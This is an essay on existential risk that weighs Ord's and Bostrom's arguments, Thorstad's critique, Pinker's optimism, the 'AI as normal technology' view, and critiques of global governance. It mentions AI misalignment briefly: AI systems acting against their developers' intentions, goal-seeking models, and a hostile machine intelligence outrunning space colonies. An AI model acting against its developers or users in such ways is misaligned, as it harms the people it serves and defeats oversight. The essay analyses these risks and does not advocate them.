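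Ord did not give new numbers in 2024, explaining that he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none had moved that far. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer following the worst path and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On pandemics, he weighed the poor performance of health agencies during Covid-19 against the arrival of several vaccines within a year. On AI, he worried about a race between the largest technology companies but welcomed the new interest from governments.

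In 2024 he had also been somewhat reassured that language models did not pursue goals of their own. By November 2025, when he gave the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he thought newer training methods had made them more like goal-seeking agents again. He called AI the largest risk at the moment but gave no new figure for it.

These estimates are one person's judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the risk from pandemics could easily be higher than the risk from AI, though both would probably still be far higher than the risks from climate change and nuclear war.

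### The urn of inventions

The four threats in the table are familiar, but Bostrom has also asked what would happen if the worst invention were one nobody has thought of yet. His 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that help people, many other balls are a mixture of good and bad, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down largely to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't reliably forget how to make something.

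His best-known example, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is rare and expensive to produce. Physicists did not know this before doing the research, so they could not have chosen to draw only the safe ball.

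The easy bomb is a type of vulnerability in which a single malicious person can cause mass destruction. Bostrom describes three others. A weapon might give such an advantage to whichever state strikes first that even governments that want peace have a reason to attack. Millions of people might keep doing something profitable that does a little harm each time, until the total harm is ruinous, as with a much worse version of global warming. Or an experiment might cause a disaster through a hidden danger. Bethe and his colleagues guarded against this last type when they checked whether the first bomb test could ignite the atmosphere.

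The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The encyclopaedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists three features of this condition: states have limited ability to prevent crime, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people's motives vary widely. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. Today, 15% is 1.2 billion people. That many deaths would be far worse than the 1918 influenza but far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if nothing ever killed everyone.

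According to The Next Web (2019), Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people extremely effectively and governing the world as a whole.

A complete halt to technology would have to cover every country and would also deprive humanity of beneficial inventions. Bostrom prefers a more selective approach called differential technological development, which is quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a set of extracts from the paper. Governments would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This would help, but a single country that didn't take part could still invent a technology that destroys civilisation.

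Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. In the earlier example, a million people could each make a deadly pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any given year. If education and fairer societies cut that chance by 90%, the annual risk of a release would fall from 63% to about 10%, but the risk of at least one release over ten years would be 63%.

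Preventive policing deals with the lone attacker, whom police would have to stop before the first attack. It does much less about a government tempted to strike first, or a harmful industry that every country profits from. For those, Bostrom looks to global governance, a way for the world to settle its most serious conflicts and enforce the outcome. Policing also depends on global governance, because an attacker could work from a single country with lax controls.

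Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He then discusses their drawbacks, which for many readers include the danger of a worldwide police state. The urn metaphor also leaves out the way an invention can make an earlier one less dangerous, as a vaccine does with a virus, so whether a ball is black may depend on what people have drawn before it.

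Still, Bostrom's argument would require far more of states than Rees's proposals. Rees mostly wants better warning and outside checks on risky experiments, and he accepts that some risk will remain without universal surveillance. Under Bostrom's argument, states could not accept that risk if an easily made black ball were invented. Each state would have to watch its own people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt, and submit to outside enforcement if it failed. Governments might also need to build such a system before the invention appeared, when they would have least reason to accept it.

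Other longtermists ask for less than this. In the 2026 interview, Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. He also put a good deal of hope in moral norms, pointing out that preventing human cloning doesn't require a guard in every laboratory, because most researchers don't want to clone people. Such norms could restrain a profession, but they would do little to stop the one person in a million whom Bostrom has in mind.

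### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can weaken the longtermist case for reducing it, although people usually assume that a higher risk justifies more spending. He grants longtermists their values, including the value of future lives, and disputes only their calculations.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has a constant value v for each century of human existence and a constant risk r of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Humanity's expected future is therefore worth

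v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

With Ord's one in six as r, this is v × (5/6)/(1/6), or 5v. A species that faces that risk every century can expect about five more centuries' worth of value. Its chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is roughly one in 80 million, and it would need ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

Now suppose that governments cut this century's risk by a tenth (f = 0.1), from one in six to 15%, and leave later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value, v, and still has a future worth 5v, for a total of 6v. The cut therefore raises the expected value from 5/6 × 6v = 5v to 0.85 × 6v = 5.1v, a gain of 0.1v, or fv.

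The result does not depend on the size of the risk. A higher r means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even if governments removed this century's risk completely, they would gain only v.

With Bostrom's figures of a billion people a century for ten million centuries, the same cut of one-sixtieth in the risk would be worth about 170,000v. In Thorstad's model, it is worth less than a millionth of that.

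More generous assumptions increase the gain less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain becomes fv/r, or 0.6v in this example. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 6.6v. If every century has the same value but governments could cut the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, they would gain only about 0.67v.

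Planning can still be worthwhile even if Thorstad's objection is right. On his simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century of human life. A century at today's population contains around ten billion lives, so the benefit would be comparable to a billion lives, and very few policies could do as much good. But Thorstad undermines the inference that a minute reduction in risk has an enormous benefit. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and helping a few people out of poverty could well be worth more.

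### The reply that the danger will pass

The model's obvious weakness is its assumption that the risk stays constant. Ord's one-in-six estimate was for one particular century, and he did not suggest that the risk would stay that high forever. Many longtermists think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. On this view, the risk will fall to a much lower level if humanity survives.

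Suppose the danger lasts only for this century and then drops to a constant level r′. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × r × v/r′

If r′ is one in a thousand per century, the cut from one in six to 15% gains about 17v instead of 0.1v. If r′ is one in a million, it gains about 17,000v. A high current risk again makes the cut more valuable, because humanity can expect a long future if it survives that risk.

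The reply works only if the later risk is extremely low. Even a fall to one in a hundred per century would make the cut worth only 1.7v.

The danger also has to pass quickly, because surviving this century is worth much less if many equally dangerous centuries follow. With a later risk of one in a thousand, a perilous period of five centuries would reduce the gain from 17v to about 8v, and twenty centuries would reduce it to 0.6v.

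The safety also has to last, and Bostrom gives some reasons to think it could. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet can't kill everyone. A very advanced civilisation would have fewer dangerous inventions left to discover and would be better at foreseeing them. But colonies would be poor protection against a hostile machine intelligence that could travel as easily as the colonists. Ord puts more weight on institutions, and describes a future state of "existential security" in which norms and treaties keep the risk low. Thorstad's doubt that institutions founded today could control risks millions of years from now applies here too.

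*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an online forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, longtermists don't have to be sure that the danger will pass. Someone who gave a 99% chance to Thorstad's constant risk and a 1% chance to the version in which the later risk is one in a million would still value the cut at about 170v. Nearly all of that value would come from the 1%, and nobody has much evidence for that number.

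The reply is also in tension with Bostrom's urn argument. If people keep inventing things, they keep drawing balls from the urn, and on Bostrom's account the danger ends only when states have built the policing and global governance to deal with a black ball. A longtermist who relies on both arguments therefore needs those institutions to work for thousands of centuries, when no state has yet lasted a hundred centuries.

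## The optimists' case that the danger is overstated

Rees and the longtermists disagree about how much worse extinction would be than collapse, but they all think a catastrophe this century is fairly likely. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts it. He devotes a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to existential threats, in which he criticises Rees's 2003 book, among others.

In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker calls the threats of climate change and nuclear war real and "nowhere near being solved". His remedies for nuclear weapons include stronger international institutions and verified cuts in arsenals. He and Rees could support much the same arms-control treaty. They disagree mainly about engineered plagues, hostile machines and other disasters that have never happened.

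### Predictions that failed

Pinker's main example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that banks, aircraft and power stations would fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker doubts that the repairs explain this, because many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble either. That is a good argument, although a business that did nothing may still have relied on banks and software that others had repaired.

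Forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted resources failed too. Farmers grew more food, families had fewer children as they escaped poverty, and rising prices led people to save scarce materials or find substitutes. Rees concedes that the environmental predictions of the 1970s were far off, but thinks some of the dangers may only have been postponed. The forecasts also concerned problems that develop slowly. The price of copper rises for years before the metal runs out, which gives people time to adapt, but they might have only weeks to respond to a new pathogen.

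The most relevant failed prediction is nuclear terrorism, which experts had been predicting for forty years when Pinker wrote and which has never happened. If the annual chance had been 5%, the probability of forty years without an attack would have been about 13%, so the record counts against the more pessimistic experts. If the annual chance had been 1%, that probability would have been 67%, so the record is only weak evidence against a risk of that size, which would still be worth a good deal of effort to reduce.

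Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to observe it. Anyone who looks back on human history will therefore find that humanity has survived, whether it was safe or merely lucky. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk of extinction. John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

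Philosophers still argue about such cases, but the problem is much smaller for disasters with survivors. A war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of witnesses, so the absence of such a disaster since 1945 is fairly ordinary evidence in Pinker's favour, limited mainly by the short record.

### Few people want mass death

Rees fears that millions of people will be able to make a dangerous pathogen. Pinker replies in his chapter that hardly anyone wants to kill enormous numbers of strangers, and that those who do seldom have the skill, patience and helpers to succeed. Someone with years of scientific training usually has a career, a family and colleagues who might notice something odd.

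If Pinker is right and each person's annual chance of releasing a pathogen is closer to one in a billion than one in a million, the 63% risk in the earlier example of a million people falls to 0.1%. Most attempts would also fail. An attack with six necessary steps, each with an even chance of success, would work one time in 64. But attackers can try again and learn from their mistakes, and better tools could make several steps easier at once.

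The dispute about lone attackers therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. The lack of successful attacks so far supports Pinker, but until recently very few people were able to carry one out, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if millions could.

The rarity of malice also does not prevent accidents. Pinker bet Rees $400 that neither bioterror nor bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Ridley, a friend of both men, says Pinker now thinks there is a 60% chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

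### Falling violence and rare extremes

Pinker also relies on long trends. By his figures, the share of the world's people killed in war each year had fallen to less than a quarter of its 1980s level and about an eighteenth of its level in the early 1950s. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 on what principle we should expect only deterioration ahead when we see "nothing but improvement behind us". Pinker accepts that such trends "cannot automatically be extrapolated", but thinks many of them are a good bet to continue.

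A long decline in deaths from house fires is good evidence that houses have become safer, because there are many fires and none kills a large share of all victims. War deaths are different because a few enormous wars account for so many of them, a pattern statisticians call fat-tailed. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied about two thousand years of armed conflict and found that the tail was so fat, and the gaps between the largest wars so long, that the quiet decades since 1945 were no evidence of a change. If wars that kill ten million people occur at random, once a century on average, an 80-year gap has a probability of about 45%. Cirillo and Taleb also argued that the historical average understates the true danger, because even a long record can easily miss the worst events.

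Pinker answers that the mathematics of fat tails is little help in measuring such a risk, because the data points at the extreme are so few that they stray from any smooth curve, and "all we know is that very bad things can happen". This is a fair criticism of anyone who derives a precise risk of world war from past wars. But if nobody can estimate how likely the extremes are, Pinker can't use the trend to show that they are unlikely either.

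His evidence for a decline in ordinary violence is much stronger, since it includes murder rates, which do not depend on a few huge events. But a peaceful population could still face a growing risk from its few violent members. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, Schneier, a security expert, notes that a single attacker can do more damage as technology improves. If the number of would-be killers fell by 90% while the number of people each could kill rose a thousandfold, expected deaths would rise a hundredfold.

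### Safety through knowledge

Pinker's best reply to Schneier is that technology also strengthens defences. Astronomers can now track large asteroids and engineers could nudge one off course, while earlier generations could do nothing about them. NASA has worked out a way to cool the magma under a very large volcano by pumping water through it. Pinker concludes that this era is "uniquely safe" from natural hazards.

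Pinker draws here on the physicist David Deutsch, quoting his observation that people must once have died of cold on top of the materials for a fire because they did not know how to light one. The weather killed them, but a deeper explanation is "lack of knowledge". In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch applies this to civilisation as a whole. He argues that some dangers will always be unforeseen and no precaution can guard against them, so a society's best protection is its general ability to solve problems, which grows with its knowledge and wealth. He considers forecasts like Rees's unsound because the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

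Deutsch is clearly right that faster research helps against natural hazards. Asteroids do not become more frequent as science advances, so faster research brings the defence sooner. It is less clear that speed helps when research also creates the danger.

Suppose that a dangerous invention appears every 20 years, that a defence takes another ten, and that the chance of disaster is 1% in each unprotected year. Each invention then carries a risk of about 10%, and because society is unprotected half the time, the average risk is 0.5% a year. If all research doubles in speed, an invention arrives every ten years and its defence five years later. The risk from each invention halves to about 5%, but inventions come twice as often, so the average is still 0.5% a year. To lower the average, people have to speed up the defences more than the dangerous inventions. Bostrom calls this differential technological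 development, and it means governments or funders must sometimes choose what to hold back.

Dyson called the harm done by holding research back the "hidden cost of saying no". It is hidden because the people a forbidden discovery would have saved never learn what they lost. Suppose a line of research would lead to a vaccine that saves 500,000 lives a year, and regulators delay it by a year. In a world of eight billion people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than one in 16,000.

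Rees illustrates the dilemma with particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. He thinks the public might reasonably demand odds of a billion to one against such a disaster, and he would feel uncomfortable promising those odds. But he also thinks the experiment is very unlikely to lead to a new source of energy for the world. The decision then depends on comparing two very unlikely outcomes. Dyson's argument is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent ban, because scientists can still run a postponed experiment, while the destruction of the Earth would be irreversible.

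### The price of alarm

Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and recalls that the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons. He adds that nuclear powers refuse to rule out striking first partly so that they can use nuclear weapons in response to bioterror and cyberattacks.

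These are serious examples, but in each one a government responded to a feared enemy with weapons. Rees asks for a system that lets a farmer report a strange sickness quickly, and a false alarm there would lead only to some laboratory tests. Pinker's argument is therefore a good reason to be wary of pre-emptive attacks and emergency powers, but it doesn't justify neglecting early warning.

Pinker also thinks that people can worry about only so much, and that a long list of exotic dangers distracts them from climate change and nuclear war. Sinha (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion that September and that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Attention is limited, but some precautions help against several dangers. A hospital with spare beds and stored fuel is better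 prepared for a pandemic, a cyberattack or a war.

Pinker worries most that people who expect doom will stop trying to prevent it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, also found that nearly 80% of all respondents wanted to transform their way of life to create a better future, so many people evidently agreed with both statements. The scientists who founded Pugwash also organised because they were frightened.

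### Machine intelligence as a normal technology

Pinker is most dismissive of the danger from AI, which he compares to the Y2K bug. He argues that a designed intelligence need not want power, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be unlikely to put it in charge of the world without testing it. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity as normal too.

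Optimists expect AI's effects to take decades because a better model changes little until companies build products around it and organisations change how they work. Electric dynamos raised productivity little for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone.

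Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to guard against misuse by building resilience rather than restricting access. Nobody can tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender is planning a sales campaign or a fraud, so they would rather improve email filters than try to build a model that criminals can't misuse. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for materials. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could settle the question. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

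Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified this position more than changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they maintained that it would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the technology. They also separated their economic argument from their safety argument, so readers can accept one without the other.

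In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal after all, accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not their account of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They did not expect a smooth transition, and they named schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended. But they still thought that restrictions would buy a few months at most, since rivals soon match the best models and need no scarce material like enriched uranium to do so. They also warned that a government that neglects resilience may end up imposing harsher and less effective controls.

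Events since then have tested their view. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. A week later, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they would expect rapid progress in a field like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt hurts nobody. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, found people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

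A better objection is that the slow adoption they expect would make resilience harder to achieve in time. If organisations take years to change how they work, hospitals and power companies will take years to strengthen their defences, and attackers do not have to wait. AI could speed up the defenders' work too, and theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why it could not eventually do anything a person can, including managing other AI systems. But then adoption might no longer be slow, and governments would have less time to adapt.

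Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the median outcome, and they give no probabilities for the others. Planning against catastrophe, like buying insurance, depends mostly on the bad outcomes far from the median. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI may be predictable in its typical effects and still carry extreme risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". A government that was 90% sure of their view would therefore still have to plan for a one-in-ten chance of a very different world. Better defences for hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be worth having in either case, but restrictions on AI itself would be much harder to justify if their view turned out to be right.

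## The case against entrusting survival to central planners

Some critics think the optimists are wrong about the dangers but still don't want a few experts, or a powerful world authority, to take charge of human survival. Some of them object to who would make the decisions. Others fear that a global authority would become a tyranny, or doubt that anyone can predict disasters well enough to plan against them.

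### Who decides which risks to take

The democratic critique comes partly from inside the field, including from Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found. In *Democratising Risk*, an essay first released in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) attack what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. This approach combines longtermism with two other beliefs: that humanity should explore ways of living beyond its present biology, and that the best future is the one with the most total well-being.

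Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the second belief. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the respondents were men.

These beliefs matter outside academia because they affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably, but without major technical progress, would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. A government that adopted this definition would also accept that judgement, perhaps without noticing. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

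Cremer and Kemp worry even more about "response risk", the harm that a response to danger can do. Governments often react to a threat by seizing emergency powers, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. That is weak evidence, because leaders may use more powers when they expect more deaths. A better example is the United States, which responded to the danger of nuclear war by letting the president alone order a launch and by building up a system of military secrecy that has lasted for decades.

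The worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a defence against a black ball has a similar problem. Cremer and Kemp point out that armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states would run the system, and these are also the main creators of dangerous technology. The organisations best able to cause a catastrophe would therefore keep constant watch on individuals such as a lone biologist.

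In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) looks for the same pattern in history. A "Goliath" is a large society built on hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest, and Kemp thinks the whole world now forms a single one. Ikenberry (2026), reviewing the book, lists the causes of collapse that Kemp finds in past empires, including inequality, corruption, overreach and poor leadership. By Kemp's figures, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, states last 326 years on average, but the largest last only 155.

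This striking difference does not show that hierarchy causes collapse, because small states have hierarchies too, and the largest states were often empires with long borders and many conquered peoples. Kemp also thinks some collapses leave people better off, citing Somalia after its dictatorship fell. But Somalis could still trade with functioning countries, which nobody could do after a global collapse.

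The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, objects on ethical grounds, arguing in the 2023 book *Human Extinction* that extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who go through it, and that the absence of later generations is no further loss. On this view, the war in Parfit's comparison that kills everyone is only slightly worse than the one that kills 99% of people. Cremer and Kemp cite Torres and Peter Singer, who warn that people who weigh present harms against a vast future could justify almost anything.

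These critics do want societies to act. Torres has urged researchers to stop trying to build general machine intelligence and to make systems for well-defined tasks instead. On El Podcast, Kemp proposed curbing the power of the very rich and regulating AI and nuclear weapons, among other measures. Cremer and Kemp favour bans on dangerous technologies, a wider range of people in the field, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve its recommendations. As evidence that states can give up a technology, they cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam.

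Some evidence suggests that democracy helps in a crisis. *No Place to Hide?*, which Kemp co-wrote, cites research that found fewer Covid-19 deaths in more democratic island nations and less excess mortality in places with lower income inequality. But it also lists high state capacity and a clear hierarchy between levels of government as sources of resilience, which supports the case for central planning.

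The planners' best reply is that a worldwide ban needs inspectors and someone powerful enough to enforce it. The weather treaty required governments to give up a weapon of doubtful value, and they would probably resist much harder if they had to give up a technology that promised wealth or victory. An epidemic that doubles every few days also leaves no time to call an assembly, and nobody should publish instructions for making a pathogen for the sake of public debate.

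Citizens could still decide in advance how much risk to accept and which emergency powers should expire. Voters may be as short-sighted as Rees fears, but Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that people often become more willing to act after studying a problem together, as members of citizens' assemblies on climate change did.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could itself be the catastrophe. He makes the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan asks why the main ones did not last.

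He thinks they fell because of succession, not because their policies failed. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Their successors were less willing to keep killing, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn little from other countries and fall behind them, until they could overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

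A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its future leaders would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan adds that new technology might solve the succession problem, for example if brain scans exposed doubters in the ruling party or medicine kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

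These numbers do not quite fit his text. If the risk is 25% once the number of countries falls to one, a total of 5% means that the chance of such a fall is at most 20%. Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If that means a chance above 50%, his total would have to be above 12.5%. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, and his argument depends less on the 5% than on the 250-fold difference in risk between a world of many states and a world of one.

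Kemp's history suggests a very different danger. If a world state faced the same constant risk of collapse as a state that lasts 155 years on average, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be

e^(−1000/155) ≈ 0.0016

or about one in 600. Caplan could fairly answer that every state in Kemp's sample had neighbours. Both men distrust concentrated power, but Kemp fears that a global hierarchy would fall and Caplan that it would not.

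Caplan would keep many competing governments, which have to treat people well or risk losing them to other countries. He supports free trade but thinks it needs no political union. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that turning to world government for protection could prepare the way for something worse. Longtermists have to take this seriously, because a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by their own definition. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats the danger as a problem in its own right.

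Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, argues for giving up some independence by asking which you would rather lose if inspectors might search your freezer for anthrax, "Sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Bostrom replied to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan thinks any world government would begin democratically, but that if it then decayed, no free country would be left outside it.

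Rival states are also dangerous, because they build nuclear arsenals and fight wars. Suppose Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century and a world government could halve it. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would rise from (5/6)^10, or 16%, to (11/12)^10, or 42%. That gain of 26 percentage points is about as large as Caplan's estimate of the extra risk of tyranny under a single world state. The choice would then depend on whether lasting tyranny is better than extinction, and Caplan suspects it might be worse.

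Few proposals for planning go nearly that far, though. An agency that inspects reactors or reports outbreaks leaves the number of countries unchanged, so on Caplan's figures the risk would stay near 0.1%. He fears that a world environmental agency could gradually gain power over national economies and grow into a political union, as the European Economic Community became the European Union. This is possible, but it would be slow, and the United Kingdom's departure in 2020 showed that a country can still withdraw. A treaty with a right to withdraw would meet much of Caplan's objection, but it would also let a dangerous state leave.

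### Recovering from what nobody foresaw

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to the planners' faith in prediction. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his 1988 book, in which he calls anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent harm before it happens. Banning a drug is an example. He preferred resilience, for reasons close to Deutsch's. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World* summarises his argument that many of the most serious risks are surprises, so general strengths such as wealth protect people better than anticipation does.

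Suppose twenty disasters are equally likely, and a government can either prevent one of them or build enough resilience to halve the damage from all of them. If it has to guess which one is coming, prevention reduces the expected damage by 5% and resilience by 50%. If it can pick the right one 60% of the time, prevention is better. Wildavsky's case for resilience is therefore strong against unknown dangers and weaker against known ones such as nuclear war. He wanted people to learn from their errors, which they can do only if they survive them, and the abstract of his *Searching for Safety* concedes that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

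Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to a central authority (*d/acc*, 2025). This resembles Bostrom's earlier idea of differential technological development, except that Buterin distrusts whoever would choose which technologies to speed up. He points out that research funded by major governments may have caused Covid-19, and that the World Health Organisation took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

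Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, filters already clean most indoor air, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filtered air cuts this to two. If 60% of people then stop passing on the virus altogether, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, it would be 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the outbreak would keep growing. Real precautions would be less effective than this, but they don't depend on knowing in advance which virus is coming, or on knowing who released it.

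Refuges are for disasters that get past such defences. New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied which island nations could keep a technological society going through an extreme pandemic, and found Australia, New Zealand and Iceland to be good candidates. The islands would close their borders before the disease arrived, live on their own resources, and later help rebuild the rest of the world.

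Closing an island's borders in time is difficult. Suppose 10,000 people land each day, one in 100,000 of them carries the disease, and two weeks pass before anyone raises the alarm. On average, 1.4 infected people will have arrived by then, and the chance of at least one is about 75%. If the alarm comes after two days, the chance is about 18%. An island's safety may therefore depend on how quickly a doctor or farmer in another country reports the first cases.

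Islands could also help people survive a nuclear or volcanic winter. Climate models suggest that southern islands might suffer less, partly because the surrounding ocean moderates their temperature. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* also reports that 60.2% of the eruptions in one study of polar ice (1,113 of 1,850) were in the Northern Hemisphere. But an island that escapes the worst cold can still lose its trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at how New Zealand could feed itself on hardy crops if all imports and exports stopped. It leaves out food awaiting export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because those stocks would soon run out.

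Countries with poor harvests would need food that does not depend on normal sunshine. Factories can turn wood fibre into sugar or grow edible bacteria on natural gas, and some seaweeds grow in weak light. According to *No Place to Hide?*, paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that adequate diets look technically achievable even in the most extreme cases, though only if production grows quickly.

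If factories take a year to rise steadily from nothing to full output, they produce six months' worth of food in that year, and stored food has to cover the rest. A country with no harvest and four months of stores would be two months short. It would have to store more, ration from the first day or convert its factories faster, and all of these take planning before the disaster. Boyd and Wilson themselves have proposed parliamentary commissioners for extreme risk.

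Planners can accept all of this and still object that local resilience starts too late, because it cannot stop a pathogen or a war at its source. New Zealand could store food for a decade without making a war between the United States and Russia any less likely. But one country can build a refuge without anyone else's consent, so a refuge is worth having in case treaties fail.

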